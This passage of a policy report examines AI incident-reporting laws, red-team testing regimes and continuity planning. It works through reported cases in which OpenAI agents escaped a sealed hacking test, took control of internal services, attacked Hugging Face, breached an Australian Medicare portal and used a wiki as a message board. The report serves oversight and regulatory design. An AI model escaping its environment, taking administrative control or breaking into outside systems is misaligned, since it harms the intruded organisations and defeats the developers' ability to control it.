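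SB 53's exclusion for tests applies only to the deception item, and only when a test is designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill inside an isolated environment, and hadn't intended the agents to leave it. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, seems to read the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

The state has taken the narrow view. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

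On a broader reading, the 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered each incident. The reports would have been due on 4 August for the Hugging Face incident and, counting from 12 August, on 27 August for the Medicare incident. OpenAI would have had to send both reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 would not have required it to tell either victim.

### What California's emergency office may have received

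No report to the emergency office about either incident is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI sent none, because the public can't obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The office can share them with legislators and the governor, sometimes after removing what companies call trade secrets.

OpenAI might also have discussed its test environment in one of the regular summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send the office. But developers are required to summarize their risk assessments, so a summary wouldn't necessarily mention a particular alert or intrusion.

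On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds a claim of public nuisance. Neither article mentions a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, which is consistent with the state's earlier view that the attack fell below the threshold.

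The complaint also indicates how much the definition excludes. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. If none of these cases injured anyone, SB 53's loss-of-control item would not cover them, and the state's first annual summary could show zero incidents.

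OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection may be fair, but it makes the reporting gap look worse.

### Applying the other AI laws and bills

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would have given much the same result as SB 53, because they define nearly the same four kinds of incident. Their shorter 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet those definitions.

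The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face incident, because the bill covers loss of control even when no one is injured. It doesn't define "loss of control", but agents that leave their test environment and attack a company for three days should qualify on any sensible reading. The Medicare breach is less certain, because OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task and could argue that it did the task badly but remained under control.

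The AI Incident Reporting Act would have covered both incidents, because a model's attempt to gain unauthorised access is enough to require a report. The Commerce Department would first have had to designate OpenAI and its models, which seems likely given OpenAI's importance as a developer.

OpenAI has signed the EU Code of Practice, which treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, so it may have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the AI Act's duties for models concern those on the EU market, so it is unclear how they apply to an internal prototype. The EU's AI Office would have a stronger argument that they apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the attack. The Medicare breach had little impact, so it probably wouldn't count as serious.

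Under the two US bills, the date of the Hugging Face report would depend on which discovery started the clock.

| What OpenAI staff knew | Due under the FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | Due under the AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents had reached the internet | 29 May | 2 June |
| 27 June: agents had caused a security alert | 30 June | 4 July |
| 5 July: agents controlled an internal service | 8 July | 12 July |
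| 20 July: agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 27 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the reporting period had started on 5 July, a report would have been due three days before the break-in under the FRONTIER Act, but only in the middle of the attack under the AI Incident Reporting Act. The AI Incident Reporting Act would more clearly cover the May and June events, because it includes attempts to get around safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't lost control of its agents while they were still inside its own network.

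The start of the reporting period also depends on whose knowledge within the company counts. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' communications with each other, although another team had noticed some of this activity in May. If the period starts when the company "believes" something, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't started because those leaders didn't yet believe it. The FRONTIER Act's test is based on the facts the developer had learned, which leaves less room for that defence.

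The two-tier definition proposed earlier covers a model that enters an outside system, but does not clearly cover one that takes over the developer's own systems. Item 2 of Tier 1 should also include a model that "has, without permission, taken administrative control of a covered system". With that addition, OpenAI would have had to send an early warning by 6 July, the day before it resumed the evaluations. An official might not have acted on the warning in time, but could at least have asked whether restarting was safe.

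### What the victims would have had to report

CIRCIA's proposed rule would cover Hugging Face if the company exceeded the size limit for its industry or met one of the information technology criteria. The intruders reached internal datasets and several credentials, which probably counts as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

Dubach says on a personal blog that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. If the company reasonably believed by then that a covered incident had occurred, its report to CISA would have been due on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. If Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server and included it in the report, CISA could have called OpenAI, whose staff were asking on 17 July whether they were among the victims.

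OpenAI might have had its own duty to report under CIRCIA, because its agents had compromised its internal service by 5 July. The proposed rule covers only events that happen "without lawful authority". OpenAI ran the agents but hadn't authorised them to take over the service, so whether the rule covers the event depends on whether a company's own software can act without the company's authority. CISA could settle this with one example in the final rule. It would also have to decide whether the compromise of a research service was "substantial".

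Australia's SOCI Act probably didn't apply to the Medicare portal. The healthcare assets the Act covers are mainly hospitals, and its data-storage category is for companies that sell storage or processing. A statistics website that an agency runs for itself fits neither category well. The briefing's conclusion that there were no regulatory implications is consistent with this, although the briefing doesn't give the legal reasoning.

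If the Act had applied, Services Australia would have had 72 hours to report an incident with a smaller impact. If that period began when staff saw the email on 11 September, the report would have been due on the afternoon of 14 September, and the agency told the Signals Directorate about a day after that. The report would have been on time if the period began with the confirmation on 15 September.

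The SOCI Act puts the reporting duty on the operator of the critical asset, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to report under it. Services Australia also lacked the power to make outside companies tell it about breaches affecting the credentials it issues. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that a federal auditor recommended arrangements for faster warnings, but these would cover only breaches involving identifiers such as Medicare numbers, so they wouldn't have helped here.

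The same audit shows the risk of relying on victims to report incidents promptly. Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, including 117 that it reported at least 50 days after becoming aware of them.

The table below uses 20 July and 12 August as the dates when OpenAI understood what had happened. It assumes that each measure was in force and covered the organisation concerned.

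| Measure | Hugging Face attack | Medicare breach | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no report; otherwise 4 August | Probably no report; otherwise 27 August | California's emergency office |
| RAISE and SB 315 | Probably no report; otherwise 23 July | Probably no report; otherwise 15 August | State authorities |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | 15 August, if a loss of control | Commerce Department |
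| AI Incident Reporting Act | 27 July | 19 August | Commerce Department |
| EU Code of Practice | 25 July, if a serious breach | Probably no report | EU AI Office |
| CIRCIA, victim's report | 16 July | Does not apply | CISA |
| SOCI Act, victim's report | Does not apply | 14 or 18 September | Australian Signals Directorate |

### How much a shorter deadline would have helped

After OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. That was faster than any of the AI measures would have required, so a shorter deadline running from 20 July would have changed very little. Preventing the attack would have required action in May, June or early July.

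The Medicare delay is easier to divide up:

83 days = 54 days until OpenAI had recorded the breach + 29 days until it emailed the agency

If OpenAI had owed the agency a notice within 15 days of 12 August, the total would have fallen to 69 days. A 72-hour deadline would have reduced it to 57. That is a real improvement, but even an immediate notice would have come 54 days after the breach. (OpenAI may have found the breach a little before 12 August, so the detection delay could be slightly shorter.)

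Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports both claims. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but cutting the delay from 83 days to two is a much bigger gain than any change to the reporting deadline could have produced.

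Searching old records is a poor substitute for monitoring from the start. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age puts the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day. A smaller developer couldn't afford that for long, so a law should require the monitoring.

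The law should also specify how to warn a victim. An email to a public inbox at 2:42 a.m. would arguably satisfy a rule that only requires developers to "notify" the victim. A developer should have to contact a named security officer or a staffed national cyber centre, and keep trying until somebody acknowledges the warning.

### Similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Other OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in May and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepts it should be more open about such incidents.

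Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had entered three outside organisations' systems. It later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian hearing that it had found no similar breaches of the country's government websites. Meta has also reported unauthorised intrusions by its AI. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents. The disclosures can't show which developer has had the most incidents, because they were voluntary and a company that searches harder will usually find more.

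OpenAI has since adopted a public timetable for disclosing incidents. It promised to publish those that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to news reports that an Australian official quoted in September. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the timetable has the same weakness as a legal deadline that starts when an incident is classified.

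The company also wants California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the behaviour in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. It wouldn't cover an agent that damaged a system without reading anything confidential, and a monitoring requirement alone wouldn't make the developer tell the state or the victim what it had found.

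A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Removing the injury condition from the items on stolen weights and loss of control would be a good first step, provided the legislature also defines loss of control to include unauthorised entry into someone else's system.

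## Requiring tests of covered developers and their models

OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, although staff had already seen several alerts. A realistic exercise might have shown in advance that staff could misread those alerts, which no reporting deadline could have done. Infrastructure laws often require operators to run such exercises, but the US AI laws and bills mostly rely on audits and reviews of the models.

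### Five kinds of resilience test

The mildest resilience test is a self-assessment, in which a company writes its own account of how well it meets its duties. This is cheap, but nobody independent checks the account. In an independent audit, someone outside the responsible team checks records and settings and interviews staff. An auditor can confirm that the invented developer Alder has a written procedure for responding to stolen weights, but not that a tired engineer would follow it at night.

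In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident while an organiser adds complications. The exercise doesn't touch real systems, but it can reveal, for example, that two managers each expect the other to call the regulator. A vulnerability assessment checks the real systems and lists weaknesses such as outdated software, but it doesn't show how far an attacker could get by combining them.

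The most severe test is the threat-led penetration test, in which hired attackers imitate a real adversary and try to reach an agreed target on live systems. Most of the defenders don't know about the test while it is under way.

The European Union's DORA combines several of these. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be independent but can be employees. The law lists about a dozen methods, including source code reviews and physical security reviews. According to FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, these are examples, and not every firm is expected to use them all. Only selected firms must undergo the threat-led test.

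### DORA's threat-led test, step by step

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), national authorities select which firms to test, starting with systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories and any payment company that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify the test, and it can add firms of other kinds.

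Once notified, the firm appoints a small control team to manage the test. The staff who defend its systems, known as the blue team, must not find out about the test, because they would be more alert than usual. The people involved refer to it by a code name. The firm has three months to send the authority a project plan and six months to send a scope document that lists the functions the testers will attack. Both the firm's management body and the authority must approve the scope.

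An outside company then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and how. It proposes several scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. One of them can involve an invented future threat.

The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers, or red team, research the firm, break in and move from system to system towards their targets, which the regulation calls flags. They report every week to the control team and to the authority's test managers. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working password, so that the inner defences are tested even if the outer ones hold. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it endangers data or services.

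When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks from the end of the attack to write their report, and the defenders have ten. Within those ten weeks, the two sides also replay the attack together and work on weaknesses it exposed.

After the authority has checked both reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of not fixing it.

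Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test properly. A firm can get the attestation even if its defenders never noticed the attackers. This is sensible, because a firm that had to defeat the attackers to get the attestation would look for gentle attackers and a narrow scope.

Firms must repeat the test at least every three years, although the authority can ask for a longer or shorter interval. A firm that used all the time allowed would need about

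26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 60 weeks

from the first notice to the remediation plan, even with the shortest permitted attack and without counting the authority's own delays. Banks can live with that. An AI developer might have replaced the model it was running at the start, along with much of the software around it.

### How often other regimes test

| Regime | Test | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Ordinary tests of important systems | Every year |
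| DORA | Threat-led penetration test | Every three years, for selected firms |
| Hong Kong | Risk assessment | Every 12 months |
| Hong Kong | Independent security audit | Every 24 months |
| Hong Kong | Government drill | On the commissioner's notice, at most once every two years |
| Australia | Cyber exercise for a system of national significance | When the home affairs department orders one; no fixed interval |
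| UK critical third parties | Scenario tests | "Regular" |
| UK critical third parties | Incident playbook exercise | First one within 12 months of designation |

The Hong Kong Legislative Council's ordinance sets the intervals for assessments and audits, and operators have three months after each period to submit the report. Mayer Brown's *Hong Kong Issues Code of Practice Under the Protection of Critical Infrastructures* (2026) describes the limit on drills. A drill can be a tabletop exercise or a simulated attack and can involve several operators at once, according to Walsh, but it won't use an operator's critical systems or live environment. Drills therefore test staff more than technology.

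British scenario tests simulate "severe but plausible" disruption, and suppliers must share the results with regulators, as Finextra explains. The tests must be "regular", which leaves room for argument about how often to run them. The deadline is firmer for the playbook exercise, in which a supplier tries out its incident plan with a representative sample of its client firms. Under the FCA's *Assurance, scenario testing and incident management playbook exercise* (2025), a supplier must do this within a year of designation, so the four cloud and technology companies designated in July 2026 have until July 2027.

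Rehearsing with customers is worth copying for AI. Alder may plan to warn hospitals by email when its model fails, but it would need an exercise with real hospitals to find out whether anyone reads those emails at night.

### Testing the organisation and testing the model

A rule for AI developers has to require tests of both the organisation and its models. Tests of the organisation should show whether an intruder could steal the model weights and whether staff would notice and respond. Tests of a model should show whether it could attack a power grid, for example, or help someone else do so. Good results on one set of tests don't guarantee good results on the other, since a developer with excellent security may still have a model that can hack a water plant.

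Most of DORA's threat-led test can be applied to an AI developer's organisation. The testers' goal could be to show that they can copy a weights file, and they could imitate a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee. An AI law should add the developer's own agents to the list of adversaries, because they already have passwords and run code inside the network. Under DORA, an escaping agent might have counted as the one invented threat that each test may include. Since the summer of 2026 it belongs among the real threats, and drafters should make testing for it compulsory.

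Infrastructure tests are harder to apply to the model, because developers often don't know what a new model can do until they try it. A circuit breaker is designed to do one thing, so nobody needs to find out what it can do.

Some of the methods used to test critical infrastructure can still help in testing AI models. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, as security staff do when they know a test is coming, so testers should make their tasks look like ordinary work. The authority should approve the scope of the tests, which would stop a developer from leaving out those it expects to go badly.

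Leg-ups are useful too. If an attack has *n* steps and the model completes each one independently with probability *p*, then

chance of completing the whole attack = pⁿ

If an attack has five steps and the model has a 60 percent chance of completing each one, it finishes about 8 percent of attacks. Ten full attempts would all fail about 45 percent of the time, and a tester might conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. If the tester instead gives the model the answer whenever it gets stuck, the test measures the success rate at each step and shows how close the model is to completing the whole attack. A modest improvement to 80 percent per step would raise the overall success rate to 33 percent.

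Live testing should not carry over from critical-infrastructure rules to frontier AI models. A bank can consent to an attack on its own systems, but testing a model's hacking skill on the open internet would endanger outsiders who had not consented. Testers should use sealed copies of real systems instead. The remedies also differ. An engineer can often patch a flaw in a server, but a developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model may have to add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model unreleased.

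### Four US approaches

The voluntary approach comes from President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

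Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) notes that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait well over 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is probably enough to repeat a developer's own hacking tests, but it may be too short to find an ability that appears only after weeks of building tools around the model.

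The order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing. A developer could therefore release a model immediately after being told it is dangerous. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials have set the threshold sensibly. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

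MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

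If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from an agency that stalls, but a dangerous model could be released because an overworked NSA hadn't reviewed it in time. A better default would allow release only to a limited group of customers until the review was finished.

The burden on developers depends heavily on what counts as a "substantial modification". Six such modifications a year would mean 180 days of review, or 360 with every extension, so developers would have a strong reason to call their updates minor.

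S. 2938, an older and stricter US Senate bill from 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and ban the deployment of advanced AI systems whose developers hadn't complied with its requirements. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers such as Alder to retain a private tester, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Rep. Trahan's office says the verifier could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

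The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is more a political judgement than an engineering one, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The Commerce Department should publish worked examples before it issues any licences.

Illinois chose a yearly audit, starting on 1 January 2028. National Law Review explains that large developers must hire auditors who have shown expertise in frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts of interest. The auditors check whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

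| Measure | Who tests | What they examine | When | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | NSA and other agencies | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | Before release and after substantial modification | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
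| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed private verifier | Risk controls and governance | Continuously | Only if the Commerce Secretary acts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Compliance and internal controls | Yearly from 2028 | No |

An internal prototype carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a review tied to release might have come too late. A yearly audit would have had to fall in the right month to catch the problem. The FRONTIER Act's verifier would have had the best chance, because it could have asked to see the alerts from May and June.

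None of the four clearly requires a covert attack on the developer's own systems, and a drafter should add that requirement. The NSA could examine the capabilities that take classified knowledge to assess, a verifier could monitor the developer's controls all year, and a red team could test whether those controls work.

### An exercise plan for Alder

A regulator could order Alder to rehearse, on the same night, its response to a theft of model weights and to an AI agent exceeding its permissions. Combining the two is harsh, but a small on-call team might one day face both at once. The exercise should start outside office hours, since the real attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday.

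For the simulated theft, Alder places a decoy file beside the real weights, with the same size, permissions and monitoring but filled with random numbers. The testers can copy only the decoy. If they haven't reached it after eight weeks, the control team gives them an employee's account.

The testers take over a coding agent's account and run a prepared script through it. The script finds a planted password and logs in to a server that appears to belong to another company but belongs to the testers. A live model would be more realistic, but it might do something unplanned, so the first exercise should use the script.

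Staff write their incident notices as usual, but the control team redirects the notices to exercise officials at the authority and to a tester playing the server's owner, who record when each one arrives. Without this redirection, the authority might warn other developers about a theft that never happened.

The time limits for the theft should depend on how fast someone could copy the file:

copying time = file size / transfer speed

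A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief needs about 2.2 hours to copy it. If Alder limits transfers out of its weight storage to 50 megabits per second, the thief needs about 44 hours. A six-hour limit for detecting and stopping the theft therefore makes sense only at the slower speed.

Suppose Alder has the slower connection and the testers start copying at 9 p.m. on Friday. At 10 p.m. the on-call engineer sees an alert, assumes that a backup caused it and closes it. The agent enters the outside server at 1.30 a.m. After a second alert at 2 a.m., the engineer concludes that the transfer is a theft, and she cuts it off at 3 a.m. She has no time for the alerts about the agent until then. She understands them at 3.15 a.m. and stops the agent at 3.45 a.m.

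Alder sends the authority an early warning about both events at 4 p.m. on Saturday. It identifies the server's owner at noon and reaches them at 6 p.m.

| Pass criterion | Limit | Alder's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the theft | 4 hours after copying starts | 5 hours | Fail |
| Contain the theft | 2 hours after detection | 1 hour | Pass |
| Detect the agent | 1 hour after it enters the server | 1 hour 45 minutes | Fail |
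| Contain the agent | 1 hour after detection | 30 minutes | Pass |
| Notify the authority | 24 hours after detection | 14 hours for the theft, about 13 for the agent | Pass |
| Notify the server's owner | 24 hours after identifying them | 6 hours | Pass |

Detection here means that a member of staff recognises the event as unauthorised, so an alert that somebody dismisses doesn't count. Containment means staff have stopped the transfer or the agent and cancelled the passwords and accounts involved. Alder must meet every limit separately, because an average would let fast paperwork make up for slow detection.

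The testers took 135 gigabytes, about 13.5 percent of the file, which would be of little use without the rest. Alder responded well, but it had one person watching two emergencies. It could put a second engineer on call, or have its software block large transfers from weight storage until two people approve them.

The 24-hour limits follow the notification rules proposed earlier. A regulator in Illinois could use that state's deadlines instead. The other limits are guesses, and they are strict given that OpenAI took days to notice the Hugging Face attack and weeks to notice the Medicare breach. The regulator should adjust them once a few developers have tried the exercise.

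A developer that fails the test should fix the cause and retake the failed parts within 90 days. Until it passes the part about the agent, it shouldn't run hacking evaluations on models without their safeguards. The regulator should fine only developers that refuse to take part or don't make the fixes.

### Risk to live services

The European Commission acknowledges that testing live systems can crash them, corrupt data or expose secrets. Its regulation forbids testers from destroying equipment without permission or interrupting critical functions on purpose. Testers must remove any malware they installed and delete the passwords they collected. The firm remains responsible for the consequences.

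Hong Kong avoids the problem by keeping its drills away from live systems, but a drill on a copy can miss a wrong setting that exists only on the live system. A mix of live and isolated tests would work better for an AI developer. The red team could attack the real network and storage controls, with decoy weights as the target, while tests of the model's hacking skills stay inside a sealed environment. Tests that might overload the public service could run on spare chips.

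Cloud providers complicate testing because a test attack on one customer's systems might disrupt others. DORA allows pooled tests, in which several banks that use the same supplier test it together and the supplier contracts with the outside testers. Developers that rent chips from the same cloud company could do the same. A DORA test could also involve a developer directly, if banks relied on its model for an important function and included it in the test's scope.

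### Finding qualified and independent testers

DORA requires an outside red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two other members with at least two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier tests. If a firm can't find such people, it can hire others, provided it records how it will manage the extra risk.

AI testers also need to understand how models are built and how agents behave. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about clearances, because a tester who can't see classified intelligence may not know which attack methods matter.

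The shortage looks less serious for simulated attacks on the organisation. If ten leading developers each had one test a year, the country would need at most ten red teams at a time. Testing models takes a wider range of specialists, including biologists and chemists. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result.

Keeping auditors independent is harder than finding enough of them, because the developer usually pays for the audit. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the developer and so satisfies a narrow reading of the Illinois rule. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. Those reports would reveal a loss of independence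 but not necessarily correct it.

DORA has more specific protections. The most significant banks must always use outside testers, and other firms that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test. An outside company must always supply the threat intelligence, and the staff it assigns can't defend the bank's systems at the same time.

An AI law could let the regulator choose the testers and require the developer to pay a fixed fee. British financial law has a partial precedent, the "skilled person", whom the Prudential Regulation Authority (2024) defines as someone appointed to report to a regulator on a critical third party. The regulator should also approve the scope of any outside review, so that a developer can't limit it to a single week, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

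Government testers have conflicts of interest too. The NSA hacks foreign networks, so it may want to use a model it is supposed to be judging. Under the June order, access should come with suitable restrictions on use and disclosure, and a statute should spell those out.

### Tests that go stale after an update

A test result describes the system only as it was when tested. In the five-step example, if an update raised the model's success rate at each step from 60 to 80 percent, the earlier result would understate its chance of completing all five steps by a factor of about four.

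Hong Kong requires operators to tell the regulator within a month about any material change to a critical system. The regulator can then order a new risk assessment or audit of all or part of the operator's critical systems. A month is too slow for an AI developer, because customers could be using the updated model for weeks before anyone considered a new test.

DORA has a stricter rule for clearing houses and securities depositories, which must assess vulnerabilities before every deployment or redeployment of software that supports an important function. This is the best precedent for AI rules, because testing happens before the risk arises. The alternative is to define which changes matter, as the FRONTIER Act would by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications.

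An AI law should require two levels of testing, because a full capability review before every small update would be wasteful. A developer could run a short, mostly automated set of tests whenever it changed a model's weights, gave it new tools or removed a safeguard. It would repeat the full review once a year and whenever the short tests showed a marked improvement in a dangerous skill. Outside testers should keep some of the short tests secret and replace them often, or developers may end up training their models on the answers.

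Results from tests of the organisation should stay valid for longer than results from tests of a model, because a new model doesn't change how the stored weights are protected. A yearly exercise and a threat-led test every two years would be a reasonable start. But if a new model will get wider permissions inside the company than the one it replaces, Alder should repeat the part of the exercise about the agent before granting them.

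## Requiring continuity of service and a safe shutdown

A continuity duty requires an operator to plan for failures and restore its service before people come to serious harm. An AI developer may also have to stop a dangerous model immediately, even if a hospital is using it, so the law has to prepare developers for both.

### Continuity planning step by step

The British rules for critical third parties are the best starting point because they put continuity duties on the supplier itself. Under similar rules, those duties would fall on Alder, a hypothetical AI developer whose model helps hospitals sort referrals by urgency.

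Alder first has to identify the important service. The hospitals need answers within seconds from one version of one model, with the instructions they have written for it, so "access to our models" is too broad a description to plan around. When essential operators tell Alder that they depend on its service, they should therefore also say exactly what they use and why.

Alder then maps what the service depends on, including the weights, the chips, the cloud region, the login system and the safety filters. The hospitals need to map their dependencies too, because one model can reach them by several routes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's own platform, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as places to buy the same model. A hospital that bought it from two of them would still depend on a single model.

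British regulators will get better data on such dependence in finance. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that financial firms must keep registers of their material suppliers and submit them every year from 18 March 2027.

The next step is to set a maximum tolerable disruption, which is the longest outage or worst degradation that the operator may plan to accept. For the hospitals, the time limit depends on how quickly staff can do the work by hand:

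longest outage = safe backlog / (referrals arriving per hour − referrals sorted by hand per hour)

If 60 referrals arrive each hour, staff can sort 40 an hour, and up to 80 can safely wait, the hospitals can manage for four hours. If later staff cuts reduce sorting to 20 an hour, the limit falls to two hours, so the hospitals should recalculate the limit whenever staffing changes.

Under the British rules, the supplier sets a limit for each service that matters to the financial system, while banks set limits for their own services. These limits may not match. If Alder plans for outages of up to six hours and the hospitals can manage for only four, the hospitals need a fallback that can take over within four hours.

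A model needs a limit on errors as well as a time limit. Alder's model might stay online but start marking urgent referrals as routine, which could be worse than an outage because nobody would know to start sorting by hand. The hospitals should set an error limit, such as the share of urgent cases the model may miss, and check the model against a sample of referrals that doctors have sorted.

Recovery planning covers backup copies, spare chips and the order in which customers get the service back. A backup of the weights in another region lets Alder recover if it loses the first copy, but it also gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Because every extra copy adds to that risk, one well-guarded backup is probably better than five convenient ones.

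Alder and the hospitals then have to rehearse. Scenario tests can show whether Alder can restore its service, but the hospitals must practise working without it. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a developer who planned a ten-day rehearsal for losing Anthropic's Fable 5. He had Fable improve his documentation and write answer keys. He then planned to give an older model, Opus, only the code and documents and see whether it could pass the same tests. Fable became unavailable about a day into the plan.

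The last step is planning for termination. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains that designated suppliers must plan to help financial firms leave their contracts and recover their data. DORA puts more of this work on the customer. A bank must have a tested exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function, and its contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. NIS2 requires backups, disaster recovery and crisis management, but has no equivalent requirement for exit plans.

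Recovering data is only part of leaving an AI supplier. The hospitals could take their referral records and written instructions but not Alder's weights, and the instructions might work badly with another model. They should also keep a set of past referrals with the correct answers, so they can test a replacement.

A substitute model can be available but unsuitable. Suppose another company's model agrees with Alder's on 95 percent of referrals. At 60 referrals an hour, it would give 30 patients a different urgency rating over a ten-hour day. The hospitals would need to know whether those differences were mostly harmless or included patients with suspected cancer, and they can't find that out during an outage.

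### Why two suppliers may not be enough

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia left other software unable to find a widely used database. Amazon repaired the original fault in about three hours, but dependent services took most of the day to recover. Customers of British banks also had trouble, and Morrison Foerster cites the outage as evidence of how heavily UK finance depends on a few suppliers.

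Contracts usually express reliability as a percentage. A service that is available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for

0.001 × 8,760 hours = 8.76 hours a year

If a customer has two suppliers at that level and their failures are completely independent, both will be down for

0.001 × 0.001 × 8,760 hours = 0.00876 hours, or about 32 seconds a year

This calculation makes a second supplier look very effective, but it is wrong if both suppliers rent chips in the same cloud region. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from faults in that region, both would be down together for at least 4.38 hours a year, 500 times the 32 seconds.

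Switching also takes time. If the main supplier fails six times a year and the hospitals need ten minutes to switch each time, they lose an hour of service a year even if the second supplier never fails.

An annual percentage also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A supplier could meet a 99.9 percent target with a single outage of more than eight hours, twice as long as the hospitals can manage. The law should therefore require a limit on the length of each outage as well as a yearly target.

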